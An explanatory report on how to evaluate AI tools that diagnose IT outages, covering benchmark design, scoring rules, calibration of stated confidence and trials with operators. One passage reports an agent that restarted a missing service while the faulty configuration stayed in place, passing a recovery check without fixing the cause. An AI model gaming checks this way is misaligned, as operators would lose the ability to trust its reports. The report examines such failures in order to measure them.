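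Names can also reveal the answer. In one of ITBench-AA's public tasks, users cannot reach an online shop's front end, and the correct answer is a network rule named "frontend-block-all-ports". An agent can spot it just by listing the network rules, but real configuration mistakes seldom have names that describe the problem.

An organization that tests a tool on its own past incidents faces the same risk. It should give the tool only the telemetry, change records and documents that existed when the alert arrived, and leave out the postmortem.

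### Marking the parts separately

Most benchmarks require several facts at once. OpenRCA requires some combination of the failed component, the type of fault and the time it began, to within 60 seconds. An answer earns full marks only if every requested fact is correct. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) object in *EviRCA* that a single pass or fail hides why a tool failed. The tool may have missed the evidence or misread it, and each problem needs a different remedy.

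Riddell and colleagues scored the component and the type of fault both separately and together. Given all the alerts at once, the larger Qwen 3 model named the right component first in 7% of the OpenRCA cases and the right type of fault in 8%, but it got both right in only 1.9%. A tool scored on either one alone can therefore look several times better than a tool scored on both together.

The invented checkout example shows that one part of a diagnosis can be right while another is wrong. A settings change has cut the checkout service's database connections from 100 to 10, and the AI tool's diagnosis is an overloaded database.

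| Part | The tool's answer | Correct answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Checkout requests are slow and time out | The same | Right |
| Failed component | Database | Checkout service | Wrong |
| Type of fault | Overload | Wrong setting | Wrong |
| Path from fault to symptom | The database slows down, so the checkout waits | The limit drops, requests queue for a connection, so the checkout waits | Only the last step is right |
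| Evidence | Database calls take five seconds | The limit changed at 14:02, and the database answers in its usual time | Accurate, but fits both causes |
| Advised action | Restart the database | Restore the limit to 100 | Wrong and harmful |

The tool described the symptom perfectly. The symptom takes up much of the explanation, so a reader who scores the text as a whole could easily call it mostly right.

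Even marking the component requires a rule. Suppose a tool identifies one running copy of the checkout service as the cause, while the ground truth is the service as a whole. Bi and colleagues count this as correct because the copy belongs to the service. The mark for the type of fault depends on how broad the categories are. If a test set has only a general category for exhausted resources, that category might cover both an overloaded database and a service that has run out of connections, so a tool that mistook one for the other would be marked correct.

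The path is harder to score. Riddell and colleagues checked only whether the components in a path were connected. The wrong path in the table would pass this check because the checkout service does depend on the database. Fang and colleagues used a stricter method, tracing the effects of a known, injected fault step by step to the symptom. The models named a correct service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. Lu and colleagues, who labelled the paths by hand, found a similar gap. When the service is right but the path is not, an operator would read the name of a faulty service followed by a wrong or incomplete account of how it caused the symptom.

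To grade the evidence, someone has to decide what a sound diagnosis would have needed. Gopal and Krishnan gave an AI agent the true cause and asked it to build a chain of evidence from the telemetry. If it could, they attributed the original mistake to poor reasoning, and if it could not, to ambiguous data. Two reliability engineers checked and agreed with the labels. But an agent that already knows the answer may find a chain that nobody could have picked out beforehand, so the method probably underestimates how many cases were ambiguous.

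The advised action should be scored separately because it can be right when the cause is wrong. Suppose the tool had blamed a rush of shoppers for using up the checkout's connections and advised raising the limit. The diagnosis would still miss the settings change, but the advice would end the outage. All-or-nothing scoring would give this answer the same zero as the advice to restart the database, even though a non-expert operator would much rather have this answer.

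If an action is scored by whether the service recovers, an agent can pass without fixing the cause. Cornacchia and colleagues watched an agent restart a missing service while the faulty configuration file was still there, and it would have passed this test.

### One answer or a list of five

Many tools return a ranked list of possible causes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the true cause is listed first, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first five.

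In the checkout example, a tool might list an overloaded database, a network fault, a bad software release, a lowered connection limit and a rush of shoppers, in that order. Its top-1 score would be zero and its top-5 score would be one. A database specialist could use this list, because they could quickly rule out the first item by checking the processor graph and the database's own response times. A non-expert operator would probably act on the first item and restart the database.

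CloudIR-Bench describes its top-5 scores as an upper limit, reached only if someone can reliably pick the best of the five answers. The gap between the first answer and the best of several can be large. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a sample of failures from the online shop in OpenRCA. The first answer was entirely right in 23.2% of cases, and one of the first three was right in 46.4%.

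A longer list of guesses is also more likely to include the right answer by chance. One of Riddell and colleagues' datasets has only five types of fault, so three different random guesses include the right one 60% of the time. The larger Qwen 3 model named the right type first in 42% of cases, about twice as often as a random guess would. It included the right type in its top three hypotheses in 51% of cases, which is worse than three different random guesses, because it often repeated the same type of fault.

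ITBench-AA discourages long lists. An attempt scores zero if the model misses any of the true causes. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it named that were real. The checkout list contains one real cause among five, so it would score 0.2. This rule suits non-expert operators better than top-5 because they might act on any false item in the list.

### A wrong cause with a high score

Incident reports give the cause in ordinary sentences, so a program cannot score a diagnosis by checking whether two names match. Many researchers instead measure how similar the model's text is to the company's. CloudIR-Bench uses four of these measures. BLEU-4 counts shared words and phrases of up to four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and BERTScore uses a language model to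 compare the words' meanings in context.

The researchers tested eight models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and six open models with 8 to about 32 billion parameters. Each model received an incident's title and a short summary, and had to write the cause and the fix. It was given no telemetry, so the results do not show how well an agent would do if it could investigate.

The measures can give a wrong diagnosis a high score. For five and a half hours in July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to their support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes requests among servers. A model's diagnosis was a problem with the file-upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored highly, although it was broad and still left out the load balancer.

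According to CloudIR-Bench, the model's wrong diagnosis earned marks partly because it repeated common words such as "file upload" and "users". Descriptions of causes also tend to follow the pattern "A happened due to B", so the model could earn marks by copying A, the symptom, from the summary it had just read, even though B was wrong. The model proposed identifying the root cause, implementing a fix, keeping people informed and holding a review afterwards, which gave an operator nothing to act on. The engineers had actually switched off file attachments and undone the configuration change.

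The scores also barely separate the models. The table shows the BERTScore, out of 100, for the cause each model ranked first.

| Model | Azure | Google Cloud | Google Workspace | GitHub | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 79.6 | 79.7 |
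| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B) | 79.5 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.3 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 32B) | 79.1 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 77.5 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 77.5 |

On the GitHub incidents, only two points separate the best model from the worst. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beats GPT-5.2 on three of the five services, probably because its wording happens to be closer to the reports' and not because its diagnoses are better. The BLEU-4 scores are no more useful, since none is much above 3 out of 100. Some are lower for the best of five answers than for the first answer alone, which should be impossible under the paper's definition.

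The researchers then marked by hand the causes and fixes that three of the models had proposed for 25 incidents from each service. Only 26.4% of the causes were right, although the same models had BERTScores of around 80. Of the 99 correct causes, seven matched the company's account precisely, and nearly all the others lacked detail.

| Model | Correct causes, of 125 | Correct fixes, of 125 | Average BERTScore for fixes |
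|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 49 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 28 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 32B) | 33 | 20 | 76.0 |

The three models named causes about equally well, so their similar BERTScores for causes may be fair. BERTScore clearly failed for fixes, where Qwen3-32B averaged slightly higher than GPT-4.1 even though GPT-4.1 proposed the right fix far more often. The averages cover all the incidents and the marks for correctness cover only a sample, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

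CloudIR-Bench defends the similarity measures as a sign of whether a model has picked up the key technical terms and as a way to compare results with earlier work. However, those comparisons are only as reliable as the measures, and a BERTScore of 80 does not mean 80% accuracy.

### Letting an AI mark the answers

People can tell a load-balancer setting from a vague backend problem, but marking thousands of answers by hand is slow. An obvious alternative is to give a language model the true cause and ask whether the answer matches. Researchers call this an AI judge. CloudIR-Bench gives three reasons for not using one:

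- Language models tend to give higher marks when the same model writes and grades the answers.
- Judging a diagnosis takes specialist knowledge that general models lack.
- The marks can change from one run to the next, or with small changes in the instructions.

The risk of favouritism is the easiest to reduce, because researchers can choose a judge that is not one of the models being tested, as Riddell and colleagues did. The objection about the judge's knowledge seems weaker when the judge has the correct answer, because comparing two causes is easier than finding one. In the file-upload case, the judge would only need to notice that the model never mentioned a configuration change. Researchers can measure the judge's inconsistency by having it mark the same answers several times.

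A judge's marks still need checking against people's. Riddell and colleagues developed their marking scheme over seven rounds, each time comparing the judge's labels on 20 new answers with a person's. Agreement was near-perfect in their final check, but that check covered only 30 runs. They used the judge only to find flaws in the models' reasoning. A program could mark the causes the models named, because the models had to give a component and a type of fault, which the program could compare with the ground truth.

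Scoring against a fixed list of options is safest where possible, but it works less well for advice, which rarely fits such a list. For free text, an AI judge that people have checked on a sample is probably better than a similarity score. The sample should include vague answers, since those are the hardest to mark consistently. The judge also has to check for unsupported claims, which the one in Microsoft's Security Copilot trial ignored.

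### Benchmark results in 2026

Scores on the telemetry benchmarks have risen quickly. In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result on OpenRCA, at 11.3%. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues' system, EviRCA, reached 43.9%. It uses ordinary software to pick out the unusual readings and a language model only to interpret them.

| Benchmark | Date | Result | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
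| OpenRCA | January 2025 | 11% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Every requested fact |
| OpenRCA | September 2026 | 44% (EviRCA) | Every requested fact |
| OpenRCA, most recent fifth of cases | August 2026 | 58% (OpsHarness with GPT-5.5) | Every requested fact |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | June 2026 | 21% (average of 11 models) | The exact set of causes |
| RCAEval, most recent fifth of cases | August 2026 | 74% (OpsHarness with GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2) | Component and, where labelled, type and time |
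| ITBench-AA | May 2026 | 47% (Claude Opus 4.7) | All causes, with a penalty for extra ones |
| ITBench-AA | Late 2026 | 56% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | All causes, with a penalty for extra ones |
| Bi and colleagues' 90 cases | October 2026 | 87% (best combination) | Component only |

The latest ITBench-AA figure comes from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Two other models scored 55.6% and 52.5%, close behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

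These percentages are not comparable across benchmarks. Among the 2026 figures, the highest comes from a test that requires only the component, and the lowest from one that requires the exact set of causes and reports an average instead of a best result. The figures for OpenRCA are not all comparable with each other either. Huang and colleagues let their system, OpsHarness, learn from the earliest 80% of the cases, including their true causes, and then tested it on the rest. An organization could do the same with its own past incidents, but a newly installed tool would not have this advantage. Without this learning, OpsHarness with GPT-5.5 averaged 43% on OpenRCA.

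Prior knowledge made an even larger difference to RCAFlow, a system that Gopal and Krishnan describe. It solved 34 to 47% of the cases on OpenRCA's three systems with a knowledge base that included rules about the systems' faults, and 10 to 16% without the knowledge base. A team that has never written down how its system fails should expect results closer to the lower figures.

Accuracy also varies with the system being diagnosed. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 in Codex correctly diagnosed 57% of the bank's failures and 55% of the telecom company's, but 23% of the online shop's. The samples were small. The best telecom result, 72.7%, appears to be 8 correct out of 11 cases, so one more mistake would have lowered it by nine points.

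An operator who looks up the OpenRCA rankings may also find outdated scores. Microsoft's OpenRCA page still lists 11.3%, from January 2025, as the top score. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with 34.9%, but lists no other model.

### What vendors' accuracy claims leave out

Companies that sell AI tools for incidents often test them on private data. Rootly, which makes incident-management software, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found root causes about as accurately as the more expensive Opus 4.6, and that both comfortably beat Opus 4.5 on its hardest investigations. The tests used real incidents from its own platform, which may well be more realistic than a public benchmark. But Rootly has not released them, so outsiders cannot check who decided the true causes, whether vague answers counted as correct, or whether any answers had leaked into the data. Customers also cannot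 tell from "about as accurately" how often either model is wrong.

Vendors also build benchmarks. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* runs an online shop made of 19 services and gives agents live access to its telemetry and source code. Traversal argues that earlier benchmarks usually left out at least one of the sources that engineers rely on during an outage. The criticism is reasonable, and a test that includes these sources should be closer to real work. But a company that designs both a test and a product it evaluates has many chances to favour its own approach, even unintentionally.

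A claim such as "90% accurate" could mean that the tool's first answer named the right component and the right fault in 90% of a customer's outages, or that one of its five suggestions mentioned the right service in 90% of simulated failures. To find out which, a buyer can ask for the number of cases, the rule for marking an answer correct, how often the first answer was correct, and how often the advised action would have worked. The buyer can also ask how the tool did on systems it had never seen, since the buyer's own system will be new to it at first.

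## Checking whether the stated confidence can be trusted

The sample explanation that CNCF published ends with a confidence of 0.87. An engineer who knows the payment service can ignore that number and judge the diagnosis from the evidence. For a non-expert operator, the number may be the only part that seems to show how far to trust the rest, which is a good reason to check it against the tool's track record.

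### What a confidence figure should mean

A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration depends on what counts as correct, so the same tool can be well calibrated if a diagnosis only has to name the failed component, but overconfident if it has to give the full cause.

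The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the diagnoses into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of diagnoses, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all the bins. The Brier score compares each diagnosis with its outcome instead:

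Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula, p_i is the stated confidence, and y_i is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

Suppose an AI tool states 90% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses, and 60 are right. All 100 fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The Brier score is the average of 0.01 for each right diagnosis and 0.81 for each wrong one, which is 0.33. If the tool had stated 60% every time, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.24. The operator would then know to be careful, but still couldn't tell which 40 diagnoses were wrong.

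Discrimination is how well a tool's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A tool that always gives the same confidence figure scores 0.5, even if it is well calibrated.

A team can check a tool's calibration by recording its stated confidence for each incident and, later, whether the confirmed cause matched its diagnosis. A large gap between confidence and accuracy shows up within a few dozen incidents. If a tool were right 90% of the time, the chance of 12 or fewer correct diagnoses in its first 20 would be less than one in a thousand. Telling 90% accuracy from 85% would take hundreds of incidents.

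### Letting the tool decline to answer

A tool can also abstain, which means declining to name a cause. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Suppose the tool in the example abstains on its 40 weakest cases and gets 51 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy is then 85% at 60% coverage, only five points below the stated 90%. Of the 40 diagnoses it withheld, 31 were wrong and nine were right.

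The stated confidence can't identify the 40 weakest cases, because it was 90% for every case. To sort the cases this well, the tool would need another signal with an AUROC of about 0.81. With a signal no better than chance, about 36 of the 60 answers would be right, so accuracy would still be 60%.

How sure a tool should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a right diagnosis saves an hour and a wrong one wastes three, a diagnosis with probability p of being right saves p − 3(1 − p) hours on average, so it saves time only when p is above 75%. The threshold should be higher for an operator who is likely to restart the database without checking than for a specialist. Many benchmarks ignore this harm. *I-CALM* (2026) points out that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing and can discourage abstention.

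In the other 40 cases, the operator still has an outage to deal with. A blank panel could mean that the tool crashed or that it found nothing wrong. The operator needs to know that the tool looked for a cause but found none it could support, what it ruled out, and which data it lacked. The operator also needs the name of someone to call and any mitigation that is safe whatever the cause.

*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) describes a system that Cisco researchers built to diagnose Wi-Fi faults from recordings of network traffic. The system can return the verdict "insufficient evidence", which the model must support with at least two pieces of evidence, for example that the recording stops halfway through a login. The researchers added this verdict partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had blamed a wrong password in a case where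 the recording had ended too early.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *CUADebug* (2026), which diagnoses the failures of AI agents that operate computers, instructs its model to state 0.9 to 1.0 for a clear single root cause with a strong causal chain, and less than 0.5 for weak evidence. In the invented checkout example, the wrong diagnosis, "the database is overloaded, so the checkout is slow", gives a single cause with a plausible chain, so a model could follow these instructions and still rate it 0.9.

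In the Cisco system, 71% of the stated confidences were exactly 0.95, whether the case was easy or hard. A follow-up, *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026), found an AUROC of 0.49, meaning that the stated confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones no better than chance. *ARGUS*, a diagnostic tool for cloud systems, dropped the model's own confidence after prototype testing showed that it was uncalibrated and changed between runs on the same failure.

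Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in programming in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had AI agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. In a second version, they told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average predicted success | AUROC | AUROC, looking for bugs first |
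|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but only because the model lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code. A statistical correction based on past results did much better, with an ECE of 0.01. But it shifts the estimates without changing their order, so the reviewer remains almost as bad at picking out the failures. An organization that corrects its tool's confidence this way would get figures that are accurate on average but little help with any particular incident.

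These models are about a year old, but Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also found that models were overconfident on average, and most overconfident on hard tasks. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence make agents severely overconfident, while tools for verifying answers keep their confidence more realistic. If the same happens when agents investigate incidents, an agent could become more confident as it reads more logs without becoming more accurate.

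Training may help a model predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small model that learned from recorded attempts at simulated tasks, such as online shopping. Its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Nobody has yet shown that this works for diagnosing outages.

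### Running the tool several times

Another method is to run the tool repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer. If eight out of ten runs name the database as the cause, the agreement is 80%. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that, on 100 questions, consistent behaviour across runs predicted success better than stated confidence for all three models. The advantage was modest, with an AUROC of only 0.65 for Claude.

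A model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Fifty-three members of a graduate computing course had collected the answers by asking models each question 50 times. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about as accurate. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the study used exam questions rather than outages, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check of newer Claude models.

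Repeated runs often share the same mistake because they start from the same evidence. In the checkout example, every run receives the alert about slow database calls, and none receives the record of the settings change, so ten runs could easily agree that the database is the cause. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that a small model handling airline customer service acted about as consistently on tasks it never solved as on tasks it sometimes solved. Asking a different model may not help much either, as Ding found that the smaller Claude models and GPT chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

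Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If ten runs split evenly between five incompatible causes, at least eight of the runs are wrong, and the operator should not act on any of the answers without a check. Choosing the most common answer is not a reliable solution. In the Cisco study, majority voting gave worse diagnoses than a single run, because half of the confirmed failures came out as "no issue" or "insufficient evidence". Results improved when another model compared all the candidate diagnoses with the recording. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites work in which voting raised the accuracy of multi-step agents by at most two percentage points, because early errors carry through to the end of the task.

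### Comparing with similar past incidents

A diagnosis is more believable if similar incidents had similar causes. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early study mostly by Microsoft researchers, turned this idea into a confidence score. The method searched about 98,000 past incidents for the most similar ones and gave them to GPT-4, which assessed several times whether they held enough evidence to judge the new incident and how plausible the proposed cause was. The researchers then used 2,000 incidents with labelled outcomes to convert the two resulting scores into a single confidence score.

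In a test on 3,000 more incidents, with causes proposed by several models, the method's ECE was between 0.05 and 0.08, depending on the model. Without the question of whether there was enough evidence, it was between 0.16 and 0.22. Asking about the evidence separately helps because a model that has nothing relevant to go on can still give a cause a high plausibility score.

These results are much better than models usually get by just stating a number, but GPT-4 also decided which causes were correct, using a threshold that the researchers had set with human labels. People checked only the strongest model's diagnoses in the 80–100% confidence range, and judged 86% of them clearly or very similar to the true cause. The method also needs a large archive of incidents with reliable causes, which a small shop won't have, and even a large archive may hold no useful precedent for a new kind of failure.

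Some tools calculate confidence from how the investigation went. In *ARGUS*, the label depends on how many of the tool's requests for data succeeded and how many kinds of background material it found, such as troubleshooting guides and past incidents. If every request succeeds and at least two kinds of material match, the label is "Very High". The wrong checkout diagnosis could get that label if the tool read the telemetry without errors and found an old guide and an old report about an overloaded database. The label is a useful measure of how complete the search was, but an operator could easily mistake it for the chance that the diagnosis is right.

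Of the six engineers who reviewed *ARGUS*, two found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One engineer warned that showing high confidence too early could steer the team in the wrong direction. Several wanted a label that could drop when evidence was missing but never rise above what the evidence supported.

Cisco's system calculates a score from whether the cited network messages exist and support the verdict, whether repeated runs agree, and whether a second model agrees. In the follow-up by Henry and colleagues, this score had an AUROC of 0.60, which was better than the model's own confidence but still weak. The score was also far too low to read as a probability. The researchers tried six measures of how well the cited evidence fitted together, but none clearly helped once they accounted for the size of the recording and simple facts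 about the citations. Diagnoses from larger recordings were more often right, so the amount of data may itself be a useful cue.

### How people read a model's confidence

Even when a model has a good internal signal of its reliability, readers may not receive it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people recruited online, most of whom had no expertise in the topics covered. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which participants could not see.

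The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations, which did not convey this information, reached only 0.59 to 0.60 and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which ones were correct. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's AUROC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest, not a meaningful difference. An operator may likewise find a detailed account of an overloaded database more convincing than a single sentence, even if the extra detail isn't evidence that the database is at fault.

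The wording strongly affected how much people trusted an answer. They trusted it least when it began with "I am not sure", more with "I am somewhat sure" and most with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, and found that people were better at judging which answers were right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could better tell when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to find a better answer. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

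The physicians who saw cues about the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice did improve their diagnoses, probably because they knew enough to act on their doubts. A non-expert operator usually lacks that knowledge but, unlike the people in the online experiment, can call someone who has it. A warning could therefore lead the operator to call an expert, even if it doesn't help the operator find the cause.

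The online experiment did not test the word "likely", which is common in AI explanations of failures. It seems to be unknown whether an operator who reads "likely cause: database overload" is any slower to restart the database than one who reads "cause: database overload".

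## Testing explanations with the people who will use them

An accuracy score measures how often an AI tool names the right cause, but an outage ends only when the operator takes the right action. An operator can misread a correct diagnosis, ignore it, or pick the wrong cause from a list that includes the right one.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much can go wrong when people use a language model. They gave 1,298 members of the British public everyday medical scenarios. Each person had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

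Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group was better than these people at naming conditions and about as good at choosing an action.

Part of the loss came before the model answered. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information. The rest of the loss came after the model answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, but they suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people were barely able to pick out the correct ones.

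These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. An incident tool that reads the telemetry itself also depends less on the user's description. But an operator with a ranked list of five causes still has to choose one.

Tests without real users did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while people using the model scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. It did better than real people, and the scenarios it did badly on were mostly different from theirs. Testing a tool on simulated operators therefore can't replace testing it on real ones.

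In theory, a less accurate tool can be more useful. If an operator accepts confident diagnoses and works out the rest alone, improving the doubtful diagnoses achieves nothing. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained AI classifiers for such a user. On one artificial dataset, a classifier that was 16.5 percentage points less accurate produced better results for the user and classifier together. On the four real datasets, the actual results got slightly worse, and no people took part, so this remains only a possibility.

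### Setting up a trial

The participants should be the people who will respond to failures, such as the help-desk staff or the engineers on the weekend rota. Most research doesn't do this. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowdworkers, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. A crowdworker may know as little about databases as a shop owner does, but has never seen the shop's software. If both specialists and non-experts will use the tool, the team should report results for each group separately.

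Next, the team chooses faults and injects them into a copy of the system, so that customers aren't affected. A small pilot is worthwhile for finding faults that everybody or nobody can fix, which are useless for comparing groups. For *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had ten people try 20 tasks and then split the tasks into two equally difficult sets. The team should also agree in advance which actions count as right, harmless or harmful for each fault. Bean and colleagues had three doctors revise each scenario until all three agreed on the best action.

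The wrong diagnoses should come from the tool's own mistakes, because an invented one may be too implausible to fool anyone. The available readings must also contradict each wrong diagnosis, or operators could reject it only by guessing. In the hypothetical checkout failure, caused by a lowered connection limit, "overloaded database" meets both requirements.

The trial then compares three randomly chosen groups on the same fault:

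- One group has no aid at any point.
- Another has the tool and gets a correct diagnosis.
- The last has the tool and gets a wrong diagnosis.

The two groups with the tool first work through about five other faults that it diagnoses correctly, so that when they see the wrong diagnosis, they already know the tool as one that usually works. The group without the tool works through the same faults.

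A test needs a group without an aid, because wrong advice isn't always worse than none. In a study of 30 programmers, *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) compared those with no suggested patches, those with automatically generated patches, and those who also had a tool for sorting through the patches. Even when every patch was wrong, people with the sorting tool repaired 27% more bugs than people with no patches, and took 13% less time. Reviewing the patches apparently helped them understand the bug, though the groups were so small that the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Program Repair* (2022) found more mixed results. Reports from repair tools helped people fix more bugs correctly, but also had a negative effect on the correctness of patches. People spent longer on incorrect patches and were still easily misled.

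One fault might happen to suit one group, so it helps to rotate the faults. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020) assigned its aids to tasks with a Latin square, in which each aid appears equally often with each task and in each position. A trial of wrong diagnoses can rotate which fault comes last, but the wrong diagnosis always has to come last.

For the main comparison, everyone in a group should read the same saved explanation, because a live chatbot's answers vary too much. In the medical study, two people described the symptoms of the same brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Operators can then question the live tool in a second, smaller trial.

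### What to record

| Measure | What to record | In the checkout trial |
|---|---|---|
| First action | The first change the operator makes to the system | Restoring the limit, or restarting the database |
| Harmful actions | Every action on the list agreed in advance | A restart that cuts off other users of the database |
| Time to recovery | Minutes from the alert until the service works | Minutes until customers can pay |
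| Checks made | Readings opened before the first action | Whether the operator compared the database's own response times with the checkout's |
| Calls for help | Whom the operator called, and when | Whether the call came before or after a restart |

The operator's first action matters most, because later actions may only repair the damage it caused. If a non-expert operator calls the right person without first doing anything harmful, that should count as a good response, even if the outage lasts a little longer.

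Some operators will never fix the fault, so they will have no repair time to record. If the team averages only the successful attempts, a group can look fast because its weaker operators gave up. The team can avoid this problem by measuring the share of operators who restore the service within a set time, such as 30 minutes.

The number of checks can also be a misleading measure of how careful people are. In the life-support experiments, Manzey and colleagues separated the readings a student needed to confirm a diagnosis from those that were relevant but not necessary. Over the session, students opened fewer of the unnecessary readings but still opened about 93% of the necessary ones. A simple count would have made them look increasingly careless when they had mostly become more efficient.

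Trust ratings cannot replace these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Each person can be surprised only once

After catching a tool in an error or suffering from one, people treat its next diagnosis differently, as the life-support students did. Each participant can therefore supply only one result about how people respond to a tool's first error, so showing ten wrong diagnoses to each of ten operators produces at most ten such results, not 100.

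The wrong diagnosis should come last and without warning. Manzey and colleagues told every student to expect five blocks of work, even though some would stop after one, so that nobody could guess when the test would end. Coworkers talk to each other, so it is safest to test a whole team within a day or two and explain the wrong diagnosis only after everyone has finished.

To learn how people will behave once they are used to the tool's errors, the team can mix wrong diagnoses among correct ones at the tool's real error rate and analyse people's responses to the later ones separately.

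Seeing an AI's errors doesn't always improve people's judgement. In a study by He and colleagues, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Most of them then did an exercise in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. Afterwards, these people changed their minds to agree with the AI less often, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The changes did not differ significantly between the study's groups, so the exercise may not have caused them, but it didn't produce the intended improvement.

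### Two rates for appropriate reliance

According to Raees and Papangelis, about half of the studies they reviewed measure appropriate reliance with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, one for accepting correct advice and one for rejecting wrong advice. Measuring either rate requires the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer.

Relative AI reliance = (wrong at first, then changed to the AI's right answer) / (all who were wrong at first and saw a right answer)

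Relative self-reliance = (right at first and kept that answer) / (all who were right at first and saw a wrong answer)

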